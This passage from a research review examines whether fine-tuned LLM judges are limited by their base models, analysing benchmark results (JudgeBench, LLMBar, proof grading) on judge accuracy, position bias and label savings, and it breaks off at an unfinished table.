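The most direct evidence for the thesis comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, which learned to write its verdict as text. The second was also Vicuna-7B, but with a new output layer that could only choose a label or give a number. The third was DeBERTaV3-large, a model about 20 times smaller that reads text but isn't built to write it.

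On JudgeLM's test, the small classifier scored 81.3% and the Vicuna model that writes its judgments scored 82.4%. They were nearly level on PandaLM's test (72.3% and 72.4%), and the classifier was slightly ahead on Prometheus's test (0.835 against 0.826). The classifier did much worse only on Auto-J's test (31.7% against 47.6%). Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because many of those examples exceed its 512-token limit.

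This shows only that the tests don't require the larger model's other abilities, not that it lost them. But the models also make similar mistakes, which is harder to explain by what the tests require. If two judges' errors were unrelated, the correlation between their scores would be roughly the product of their correlations with the reference scores. For Vicuna and DeBERTa on Prometheus's test, that product is 0.826 × 0.835, or about 0.69, but the actual correlation is 0.954. For Vicuna and GPT-4, the product is 0.61 and the actual correlation is 0.63, so their errors are almost unrelated.

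Vicuna and DeBERTa differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so their shared errors most likely come from the critique data. This is evidence against the strict claim that the base model sets the limit, at least on test data similar to the training data, where a much weaker base model does almost as well.

### Instructions, examples and critiques

If a judge has become a narrow classifier, changing its instructions should have little effect. Huang and colleagues tested this by running Auto-J and Prometheus-7B on benchmarks for factual errors, toxicity and safety, once with their usual prompt and once with a prompt that named the relevant criterion. In eight of nine comparisons, accuracy changed by only about four points or less, and Prometheus did slightly worse with the specific prompt every time. In the ninth, asking Auto-J about safety raised its accuracy on pairs of answers from 71.8%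 to 86.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges have lost the general ability to understand instructions, but the ninth result contradicts this for Auto-J. The image judges in Multi-Crit that gave the same verdict whatever the criterion had a problem similar to that of Prometheus.

Asking for reasoning before the verdict didn't help JudgeLM or PandaLM, which kept to their usual output format anyway. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.7 points on one test and 5.6 on another. The results for worked examples are less clear, because adding them to the prompt lowered both JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test (from 68.2% to 41.1%) and GPT-4's (from 75.8% to 64.9%). Huang and colleagues write that both strategies improve the proprietary models by a large margin, but their figures for worked examples don't show this.

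Huang and colleagues also tested whether written critiques help a judge trained on JudgeLM's data.

| Training data for the judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Safety pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts only | 82.7% | 72.7% | 85.6% |
| With the original critiques | 82.3% | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| With critiques by OpenAI's o1-preview | 78.0% | 66.5% | 72.4% |

The original critiques make almost no difference on the familiar test, but lower performance on the safety pairs by ten points. This is the opposite of what we'd expect if critiques taught general principles of evaluation. The reason may be that these critiques justify verdicts that were already known. In JudgeLM's data the scores originally came before the explanations, and o1-preview explained scores it had been given. A judge that has to write such a justification before giving its verdict gets little practice in working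 out which answer is better. Critiques don't always do harm, though. Kim, Shin and colleagues found that leaving out the feedback made Prometheus much worse on its own kind of data.

### LLMBar: when the wrong answer looks better

Huang and colleagues tested for bias with LLMBar, a benchmark from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). Each item has an instruction and two answers, one objectively better at following it. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing preference datasets. The 319 "adversarial" pairs were designed so that the worse answer departs from the instruction but often has attractive surface qualities, such as a polished style.

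The table gives accuracy on the natural pairs and on the four adversarial sets, which have 46 to 134 pairs each. The last column is an average weighted by set size.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | All adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 23.1% | 26.1% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 28% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 42.6% | 26.1% | 23% |
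| Auto-J-13B | 70.0% | 20.9% | 21.7% | 46.8% | 23.9% | 25% |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0% | 22.4% | 17.4% | 27.7% | 32.6% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 71% |

The trained judges scored below the 50% that guessing would give, so they seem to prefer the answer that looks better but is worse. If ties count as errors, this preference is weaker than the scores suggest, especially for Prometheus. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges' good results on their own tests may depend on superficial features.

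The results show that these judges are biased, but not whether the bias came from the critique data or was already in their base models. Neither version of the paper gives scores for those base models, which are Vicuna, LLaMA and Llama-2-Chat.

Even if the base models scored higher than the trained judges, that wouldn't show that training had created a bias. Position bias and guessing both pull scores towards 50%, as on VL-RewardBench, and a score of 50% would beat all four trained judges. For example, a base model might slightly prefer polished answers but usually pick whichever comes first. If training removed only the position bias, the preference for polish would decide more of the verdicts and the score would fall below 50%, even though the preference was there before training. To distinguish this from a bias created by the training data, we'd need the base model's verdicts with the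 answers in both orders, or its scores for each answer separately.

The 2024 version of the paper includes a result that the final version leaves out: a DeBERTa judge scored higher than the four language-model judges on every adversarial set, with about 37% overall. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from language modelling itself, which would make the base model the source, because a model trained to write fluent, verbose text may also favour such text when judging. But a weaker classifier also tends to score closer to 50% on pairs designed to mislead, so DeBERTa might look fairer only because it detects fewer differences between answers.

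*Beyond Scores* (2026) directly compares the judge Themis with Llama-3-8B, the base model it was fine-tuned from. The researchers attacked the input in eight ways while the models rated summaries, and traced which internal parts changed the rating. Much of the mechanism was already in the base model. It used the same layers in both models, 13 and 15 (numbered from the input side), and the later layers had about the same effect on the rating (0.131 in the base model and 0.125 in Themis). Training mainly reduced the effect of earlier layers, from 0.056 to 0.010, and made the rating settle at layer 26 instead of 28.

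Llama-3-8B changed its rating on about 39% of the attacked pairs, and Themis on many more. This suggests that fine-tuning can make a judge easier to influence. However, a model that gives nearly everything the same rating is also hard to influence, and the untrained LLaVA-OneVision rated this way. A changed rating is also an error only if the attack left the summary's real quality unchanged.

### Judges that learned more than one format

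Huang and colleagues describe training on a single task with a fixed prompt, but not all judges are trained that way. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, does well on most of the other judges' tests. It beats PandaLM on PandaLM's own test and comes close to GPT-3.5 on Prometheus's test (0.614 against 0.636). Auto-J-13B and Prometheus-13B share a base model, Llama-2-Chat, so the difference in how well they transfer must come from the training.

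Format may not be the whole reason, because Auto-J also learned from human preferences on a wide range of real questions, while GPT-4 wrote everything in Prometheus's data. Prometheus 2, which handles both formats by merging the weights of two judges, also suggests that the failure on pairs wasn't inherent to critic training. But Auto-J still shows surface bias despite training on a second format, judging only a quarter of LLMBar's adversarial pairs correctly.

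Training on several tasks doesn't guarantee that a judge can handle a new format either. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that an image judge fine-tuned on several tasks together struggled with MJ-Bench's pairwise format, which it had not seen, even though its training had covered the same criteria. A judge trained with reinforcement learning handled the format better.

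Users can also try to detect when a judge is outside its range. Huang and colleagues measured how concentrated the judge's probabilities were on a few possible next tokens, and sent the half of the cases where it was least confident to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 75.1%, close to the 75.8% that GPT-4 scored alone, with half as many GPT-4 calls. The measure also subtracts the base model's confidence, to isolate what the fine-tuning added, but for JudgeLM it picked out the more accurate half about as well without this step.

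### Custom criteria

In a more recent paper, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) compare trained judges with a newer general model. They built eight small datasets with 534 items in total, each with a yes-or-no label from one human annotator. The judge has to decide, for instance, whether an answer could harm a brand's reputation, reveals personal information or is factually correct. They score each judge by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's flags that were correct) and recall (the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag), so a judge needs both to score well.

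All five specialised models did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a chat model with no critic training, using a simple prompt. However, only one of the five, Prometheus 2 7B, is a general critic-tuned judge. The others are safety classifiers that detect fixed kinds of harmful content:

- Llama Guard 3 applied the custom criteria to some extent but struggled with brand harm.
- Granite 3 Guardian had the best average of the five and beat Qwen2.5 7B on four of the six datasets about undesired content.
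- ShieldGemma, in its 9B and 27B versions, did about as well as random guessing.

These four were not designed to follow additional instructions, so their failure on custom criteria is weak evidence about critic training. Prometheus 2 is more relevant because its developers trained it on a thousand different criteria. It beat Qwen2.5 7B only on personal information. Biskupski and Kleber suggest two likely reasons: it had not learned to give yes-or-no verdicts, and it relies on reference answers, which this test did not provide. The second reason is consistent with Kim, Suk and colleagues' finding that the judge agrees less with people when it has no reference answer.

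Qwen2.5 7B is also a strong model to compare against. Biskupski and Kleber started with 37 general models, and it was the only one with 8 billion parameters or fewer to pass the first round of accuracy tests. Mistral 7B, from the family that Prometheus 2 was built on, did not reach the required average F1 of 0.85. So although Prometheus 2 lost to a newer base model, it might have beaten its own. The experiment supports trying a good general model first, but it does not show whether critic training made Prometheus 2 less flexible.

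### Answers from newer models

The models that a judge has to grade also change. Singh and colleagues tested the effect by training judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and having them grade answers from stronger, mostly newer ones. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-level math problems, the weaker models solve 17% to 26% of problems on a single attempt and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each pair of answers has one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models. GPT-4o was the teacher, and no judge was trained on answers from its own base model.

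The table shows judges' accuracy on the stronger models' answers to new questions. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge gets it right with the answers shown in both orders. In each cell with an arrow, the first figure is for a judge trained on the weaker models' answers and the second is for one trained on the stronger models' answers. DPO is direct preference optimisation.

| Base model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Both combined |
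| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 41.9% → 42.2% | 33.9% → 40.9% | 55.3% → 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 41.9% → 43.9% | 54.9% → 59.2% | 53.3% → 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 46.6% → 47.7% | 65.4% → 69.7% | 65.2% → 71.1% |

All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training doesn't produce judges that generalise reliably to more capable models. But the untrained base models also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, because the stronger models' answers were harder to judge. The average loss was 3.6 points with training and 3.5 without. Training on the weaker models' answers raised accuracy by an average of 19.4 points on such answers and 19.3 points on the stronger models' answers, so almost all of the benefit carried over.

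Retraining on the stronger models' answers still improved the judges by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The average gain was 1.1 points with supervised fine-tuning, 5.2 with DPO and 5.8 with both. The largest gain was for Ministral-8B with both methods, although the paper's text attributes it to the 24B model with DPO. Retrained judges also remained usable for the weaker models' answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of the judges they would replace.

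Training the old judge a little further would take less compute than retraining from scratch. With DPO, the additional training raised accuracy on the stronger models' answers by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 for Mistral-24B and not at all for Ministral-8B. The judges trained from scratch were still about four points ahead in each case. These figures contradict Singh and colleagues' conclusion that additional training removes most of the advantage of retraining from scratch. The small differences they treat as the remaining advantage of retraining match the gains over the old judge.

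Some judges have more trouble with new questions than with answers from new models. Mistral-24B, trained with both methods on the stronger models' answers, scored 81.3% on new answers to questions from its training data and 71.1% on questions it had not seen. The untrained Mistral-24B scored about the same on both sets (37.7% and 38.0%), so the gap comes from training. The judge may have learned the correct results of the training problems, which would let it pick the right answer without checking the reasoning. The drop was largest for the 24B model, so a stronger base model did not prevent it.

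The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Singh and colleagues trained only the two Mistral-family models on it. The judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on the stronger models' answers and gained 1.3 to 4.4 points from retraining.

### How much depends on the base model and how much on the recipe

For the nine judges trained on the stronger models' mathematics answers, a standard breakdown shows that 33% of the variance in their scores is associated with the base model, 52% with the training recipe and 15% with particular combinations of the two. For the judges trained on the weaker models' answers, the shares are 39%, 34% and 27%. These rough estimates depend on which models and recipes Singh and colleagues chose, and a wider range of base models would have raised the base model's share.

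The judges trained on the stronger models' answers rank in the same order as their base models under all three recipes, as we'd expect if the base model matters. The order is less stable with training on the weaker models' answers, where Llama-3.1-8B starts behind Ministral-8B but draws level with supervised fine-tuning (41.9% each) and overtakes it with both methods combined (55.3% against 53.3%). The gaps between the judges also change. Mistral-24B is 10.3 points ahead of Llama-3.1-8B before training. After training on the stronger models' answers, its lead is 5.5 points with supervised fine-tuning, 28.8 with DPO and 11.9 with both. Llama and Ministral start 1.4 points apart, but DPO alone takes Ministral to 59.2% and Llama to only 40.9%. Adding supervised fine-tuning brings them almost level again. A base model's initial score as a judge therefore doesn't predict how well it will respond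 to a given recipe.

Because these scores require the right verdict in both orders, they mix accuracy with consistency. After supervised fine-tuning alone, all three judges still score below 50%, which is what a judge would get by guessing at random but giving the same verdict in both orders. For Mistral-24B trained with both methods, greater consistency can't explain the whole gain. The untrained model's accuracy in a single order was at most 69.0% (38.0 + 62.0/2), assuming it was right in exactly one order on every pair it failed, while the trained judge's is at least 71.1%. The same calculation is inconclusive for the two 8B models. For example, untrained Ministral's accuracy in a single order could have been as high as 64.6%, and the trained version's could be as low as 60.9%.

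## The argument that the base model's capability limits the judge

The strict claim that a judge is only as good as its base model rests on an argument with three premises:

1. To tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one, a judge needs much of the knowledge it would need to answer the question itself.
2. Critique data add little of that knowledge.
3. When a judge can't tell which answer is right, it relies on surface cues such as order, length or tone.

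If all three premises are true, a judge is accurate on subjects its base model knows and biased on the rest, so its accuracy and bias both depend on the base model. But each premise could be false on its own. A weak model might be able to check work it couldn't produce, training might supply the missing knowledge, and a well-informed judge might still be biased.

### JudgeBench: which answer is correct?

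Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench around the first premise. They reasoned that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions to which it gave at least one right and one wrong answer. Because one model wrote both answers in each pair, their style offers few clues about which is correct. JudgeBench has 154 pairs on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

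The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. The 50% baseline for random guessing applies to a judge that picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that guesses separately in each order scores 25%, or 33% if it also chooses ties at random, because it is then right twice on 1/9 of the pairs and right once with a tie on 2/9.

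Eight of the ten fine-tuned judges score below 50%, from 13.1% for PandaLM to 40.3% for Prometheus2-8x7b. Only PandaLM scores below 25%, so most of these scores don't mean that the judge prefers wrong answers.

Tan and colleagues give three reasons for the low scores in their appendix:

- **Cut answers.** PandaLM and JudgeLM can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the researchers removed the beginnings of long answers. This kept the final results but cut some of the reasoning.
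- **Ties and unreadable verdicts.** PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of 700 trials. A version of Prometheus 2 with extra training gave no readable verdict in 246. (The paper's text says 215, but only 246 makes the table add up to 700.)
- **Changed verdicts.** The verdicts of the other Prometheus, JudgeLM and Auto-J judges changed with the order of the answers on 38% to 60% of pairs.

The first two problems have little to do with the base model's knowledge. The third could come from a lack of knowledge or from position bias. Tan and colleagues also suggest that the training data contain too few hard examples to improve a judge's reasoning, but don't test this.

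### What Skywork's judges gained

The two Skywork judges are the exception. The 8B judge scored 53.4%, 12.6 points above its base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (40.9%), and the 70B judge scored 57.4%, 5.1 points above its base model (52.3%).

Neither judge gave ties or unreadable verdicts, so we can calculate each one's accuracy in a single order. The 8B judge's verdict flipped on 18.9% of pairs, and a flipped verdict is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy in a single order is 53.4 + 18.9/2, or 62.9%. For the 70B judge it is 66.6%.

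Tan and colleagues don't report how often the base models flipped, so we can't do the same calculation for them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide a rough substitute for the 8B model in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. They had Llama-3.1-8B judge each JudgeBench pair five times and took the majority verdict, which was right on 61.7% of pairs. If this is comparable with the 62.9%, Skywork's training made the judge more consistent but hardly better at telling which answer is correct. That would fit the SAGE results, where the same judge was clearly more consistent than its base model. But the prompts were different, and voting may have helped the untrained model.

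The same problem affects Tan and colleagues' comparison with reward models, which give each answer a number and no explanation. Skywork's reward model trained from Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3%, about 21 points above the untrained model, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that a specialised verifier made from a weak model can judge a stronger one. But a reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its result. Its 62.3% is almost the same as the 62.9% the Skywork judge scored in a single order, so some of the 21 points probably come from the scoring rule.

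Accuracy in a single order also allows a fairer comparison with newer models, because Norman and colleagues collected one judgment per pair.

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench, single order |
| --- | --- |
| Skywork 8B (critic-tuned) | 62.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% |
| Skywork 70B (critic-tuned) | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% |
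| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% |

On JudgeBench, Skywork's 70B judge does about as well as Llama 3.3 70B, which is a slightly newer version of Skywork's base model and has had no critic training. Both score about 30 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. So between 2024 and early 2026, progress in general models raised accuracy on the benchmark by far more than critic training could have raised Skywork's. Some of the newer models may have seen the questions in training, since JudgeBench takes them from public datasets.

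### Is checking easier than solving?

One objection to the first premise is that checking can be much easier than solving. Factoring a large number is hard, but checking the factors only takes multiplication. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the pairs. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of questions the model solved, and the second is its score as a judge.

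| Model | All questions | Mathematics | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% → 56.6% | 58.9% → 75.0% | 73.8% → 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% → 64.3% | 60.7% → 66.1% | 88.1% → 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7% → 56.9% | 63.3% → 69.6% | 66.7% → 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% → 47.1% | 37.5% → 64.3% | 64.3% → 26.2% |

The models rank in the same order whether they are solving problems or judging answers, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. This supports the first premise, but the prompt may have contributed to the result. It required judges to write their own answer before comparing the two responses, so the test partly measured their ability to solve the problem. With a plain prompt for a verdict alone, GPT-4o scored 50.9%.

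All four models were better at judging mathematics than solving it, but worse at judging code than writing it. A judge can compare the final result of a calculation with its own, but two correct programs can look very different, and a single wrong line is easy to miss. The coding figures come from only 42 pairs, although the gap between writing and judging for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 16 pairs.

Models seem to have particular trouble spotting their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. The first premise predicts this, because a model that believes a false step when writing it will probably believe it again when reading it.

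### Giving the judge the missing knowledge

If judges fail because they lack knowledge, they should improve when given it. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, provide a good test of this, although none of their graders had critic training. They collected 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems, and had experts score them from 0 to 7. Six models graded the same proofs, with and without a marking scheme that listed the steps worth points.

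The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores and the average over-scoring, in points. A negative number means the grader was too harsh.

| Grader | Error, no scheme → scheme | Over-scoring, no scheme → scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1.68 → 1.07 | 0.92 → −0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 → 1.02 | 1.03 → −0.18 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 → 1.23 | 1.57 → 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 → 1.14 | 1.50 → 0.15 |
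| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 → 1.30 | 2.58 → 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 → 1.83 | 2.61 → 1.00 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the context it gets, which matters much more than the wording of the instructions. Their results support the second claim better than the first. DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme is more accurate than o3 without one, and the five reasoning models are within 0.28 points of one another when they all have the scheme. GPT-4o, the only model tested that doesn't reason at length before answering, stays well behind. So a marking scheme makes up for a lot of missing capability, but the grader still has to be able to follow the proof.

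The experts used the same marking schemes, so some of the improvement may come from sharing their rules rather than from mathematical knowledge. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its grades moved further from the experts' scores.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports a similar test with smaller models, in which the researchers gave Qwen 3 judges a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, this raised the 4B model's accuracy from 60.1% to 70.3%. The 0.6B model barely improved there, from 44.5% to 45.8%, and got worse on ordinary chat questions. Apparently a judge has to be fairly capable before it can use a reference answer.

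Judges like Prometheus rely on such references, but someone has to supply them, and for the hardest questions that may be impossible.

### Can training add what the base model lacks?

Xie and colleagues provide some evidence for the second premise, though their method involves no training. They show a model two answers, tell it which one is preferred, and have it write a criterion that explains the preference. If a judge using the criterion picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criterion. They then use a selection procedure to keep a varied set of the criteria from 70 pairs, organise the set under five headings, and put it in the judge's prompt.

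The table shows accuracy before and after adding these rubrics, using the set derived from human preferences. RM-Bench is another benchmark for judges.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% → 45.4% | 56.0% → 58.6% | 61.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% → 80.9% | 86.9% → 88.3% | 73.1% → 75.7% |

The rubrics helped both models, but Llama with rubrics still scored far below Qwen without them. On RewardBench 2, the gap between the two models widened. Xie and colleagues conclude that their method multiplies a model's capability but can't replace it. The comparison also favours Qwen because it ran in thinking mode, which Llama-3.1-8B doesn't have.

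But the same paper lists a strong counterexample from Skywork-Reward-V2, a later series of reward models. One model in the series, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, scores 83.4% on JudgeBench and 86.5% on RewardBench 2. That is more than 20 points above untrained Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench and more than 40 on RewardBench 2. It also beats the version trained from Qwen3-8B, which scores 73.4% and 78.2%, even though Llama was a much weaker judge than Qwen before training.

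If training could only bring out what the base model already knew, this reversal would be surprising. There are several possible explanations:

- The Llama version may have had more data. Xie and colleagues give 26 million preference pairs for the Qwen version, while the Llama version's name ends in "40M".
- With that much data, a model could learn facts and typical errors that a set of 100,000 critiques doesn't cover.
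- The training data might overlap with the benchmarks, which would inflate the scores.

Reward models also don't write critiques, so a critic-tuned judge might not improve as much. The result is still evidence against the general claim that training on judgments can't raise a weak model far above its starting point. Mistral-24B's gain in the experiments by Singh and colleagues is also evidence against that claim, because the gain was too large to come only from greater consistency.

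Size doesn't seem to set a firm limit for reward models either. In Tan and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, GRM-Gemma-2B and InternLM2-7B-Reward both scored 59.4%, while InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 63.4%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the quality of the training data matters more than size.

### What a judge does when it cannot tell

The third premise is that bias appears where the judge lacks knowledge. The comparison of thinking and non-thinking judges supports this. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested Qwen 3 4B with thinking off and on, and tried to influence its verdicts in six ways: swapping the answers, claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them, naming a supposed author, mentioning the author's demographic group, adding an irrelevant sentence, and making the wrong answer wordier. Averaged over the six tests, consistency was about 85% without thinking and 91% with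 it. Thinking lowered consistency in a few settings. The largest drop, from 85.7% to 83.7%, came when the prompt named an author on difficult chat questions.

The results for each type of question are more informative than the averages.

| Questions | Accuracy, thinking off → on | Consistency after a swap, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 95.1% → 96.1% | 95.3% → 95.3% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% → 78.8% | 72.8% → 80.0% |
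| Safety | 84.2% → 87.7% | 88.9% → 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% → 96.1% | 76.4% → 96.4% |

Consistency rose most where accuracy rose most, and it didn't change on ordinary chat questions, which the model already judged well. This suggests that thinking reduces position bias mainly by letting the judge work out which answer is better, so it has to guess less. The judge has the same weights with and without thinking, so a base model's capability as a judge depends partly on how much it reasons. In Tan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% on JudgeBench at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest.

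Very small models benefit less. With thinking on, Qwen 3 0.6B scored 83.0% on ordinary chat questions but below 50% on difficult chat and on safety. The researchers take this as evidence of a minimum size for a useful judge, though the minimum evidently depends on the task.

Norman and colleagues also found that judges are less consistent on harder questions. The median rate at which 16 judges changed their verdict after a swap rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 0.077 to 0.253. The rate fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also have the highest accuracy on JudgeBench. For them, pairs with one correct answer are probably easier to decide than pairs that depend on taste.

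The proof-grading results are harder to interpret. Without a marking scheme, o3 over-scored weak proofs by 1.7 points on average, which may reflect a preference for impressive-sounding proofs or an inability to judge them. Ma and colleagues found some evidence of a preference when they examined 50 of the best grader's less reliable cases. That grader rewarded proofs that used sophisticated methods or followed the structure of the marking scheme even when a central claim was false. A grader that can't judge a proof may also give it a middling score, and because most of the proofs were weak, middling scores would be too high on average even without any preference for style.

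A judge can also fail without favouring a particular cue. On JudgeBench, Prometheus2-8x7b's verdicts often depended on the order of the answers, and 40% were inconsistent. But it favoured neither position overall, choosing the first answer 331 times and the second 328 times.

The Skywork judges show that better knowledge doesn't always mean less bias. We can work out from their totals which position each judge favored when swapping the answers flipped its verdict. The 8B judge picked the first answer in both orders on 31 pairs and the second on 35, so it had no clear preference. The 70B judge was more accurate, but it picked the first answer in both orders on 52 pairs and the second on only 12, which suggests it relied much more on position when it was unsure.

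### Are stronger models less biased?

If we rank 21 general-purpose models from Norman and colleagues' audit by accuracy on JudgeBench and by position bias on MT-Bench, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.64 (−1 would mean that a more accurate model always has less bias). So more capable models tend to have less position bias, but there are many exceptions.

Anthropic's models fit the pattern, with a position bias of 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.015 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.041 for the small Haiku 4.5. Google's don't fit it as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest bias of all, at 0.002, while Gemini 2.5 Flash has a bias of 0.125, although their accuracy on JudgeBench is similar (83.8% and 80.4%). The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more accurate than 2.5 Pro but also more biased, at 0.038. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is both more accurate and more biased than its mini version.

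Differences this large between related models suggest that position bias depends on the details of a model's training as well as its capability. If so, critic training could reduce the bias without making the model more capable, as it did for most of the judges in SAGE.

Norman and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would have a position bias below 0.05 because they are built to reason before they answer. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But the researchers had suppressed reasoning in all three models, partly to keep the judges comparable, so this isn't a fair test of whether reasoning reduces bias.

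Self-preference doesn't consistently follow capability either. Ma and colleagues had three models grade one another's proofs and their own, using a marking scheme and a reference solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points, while o3 over-scored the same proofs by 0.31 and DeepSeek-R1 by 0.96. The best grader, o3, under-scored its own proofs by 0.37 points. Yet all three models, including o3, made their largest errors on their own proofs.

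### How many human labels can a judge save?

Even if training or a statistical correction removed all of a judge's bias, its limited accuracy would still matter. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

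In this setting, developers want to know how often a new model answers correctly. Human labels are reliable but expensive, while the judge can mark any number of answers almost for free. To correct for the judge's bias, the developers have people label a small random sample of answers, measure the judge's average error on that sample, and subtract it from the judge's overall result. The estimate is then unbiased, but it still has a random error that depends on how well the judge's marks track whether the answers are correct.

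The simplest case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that:

- every answer is either right or wrong, and the judge passes or fails it;
- people label a random sample of the answers;
- the judge marks as many answers as the developers want;
- the judge's marks are correct no more often than the model's answers are;
- the judge is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one.

Let p be the model's accuracy and n the number of human labels. Without a judge, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. With the judge's marks and the best possible correction, it is

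p(1 − p)(1 − ρ²)/n

The judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the truth. Under the conditions above, ρ² is at most 1 − 1/(2p), so the factor is at most 2p. Since p is at most 1, the judge can save at most half the labels.

For example, suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the judge's marks are correct 80% of the time. In the best case, the judge fails every wrong answer, which is 20% of the total, and its only errors are right answers that it mistakenly fails, which are another 20%. Everything it passes is right, so the only uncertainty is about the 40% it fails, half of which are right. The variance for a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10, so the developers need 625 labels instead of 1,000.

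Most judges would save less, because they make both kinds of error. A judge that passes every answer is also correct 80% of the time in this example, but it saves no labels. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) instead recommends measuring a judge by the average of two rates: the share of right answers it passes and the share of wrong answers it rejects. The judge that passes everything scores only 50% on that measure.

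The limit depends on its conditions. If the developers in the example already knew that every answer the judge passed was correct, they could have people label only the answers it failed, and 250 labels would be enough. But they would usually need human labels to find that out.

The result means that training a critic to be less biased saves few labels, because a correction can remove the bias anyway. To save more than half of the labels, training has to make the judge more accurate than the model it is judging. That is hardest with the newest models, which may be better at the task than any available judge. It is more realistic on tasks where checking is easier than solving, since a judge can then be more accurate than the model even if it couldn't have produced the answers.

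## Training aimed directly at biases, and critics trained by reinforcement learning

Ordinary critique data can leave a bias in place, or even strengthen it, because the biased verdict is often the right one. For example, if the longer answer wins most of the training pairs, the judge learns to use length as a cue. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, suspect this happened to many critic-tuned judges, because most of the preferred answers in their training data were written by GPT-4, which tends to write long answers.

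Targeted training teaches a judge not to base its verdict on a biasing cue, such as the order of the answers. Developers can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, add pairs in which the worse answer has the feature the judge tends to favor, or change what the training rewards.

### Showing each pair in both orders

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) added copies of their training examples with the two answers and their GPT-4 scores swapped. Without training as a judge, the 13B version of their base model, Vicuna, failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the questions, so the useful comparisons are between trained judges. The last two columns of the table give the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changed the verdict in favour of whichever came first or second.

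| Judge and training data | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict after a swap | Favours first | Favours second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
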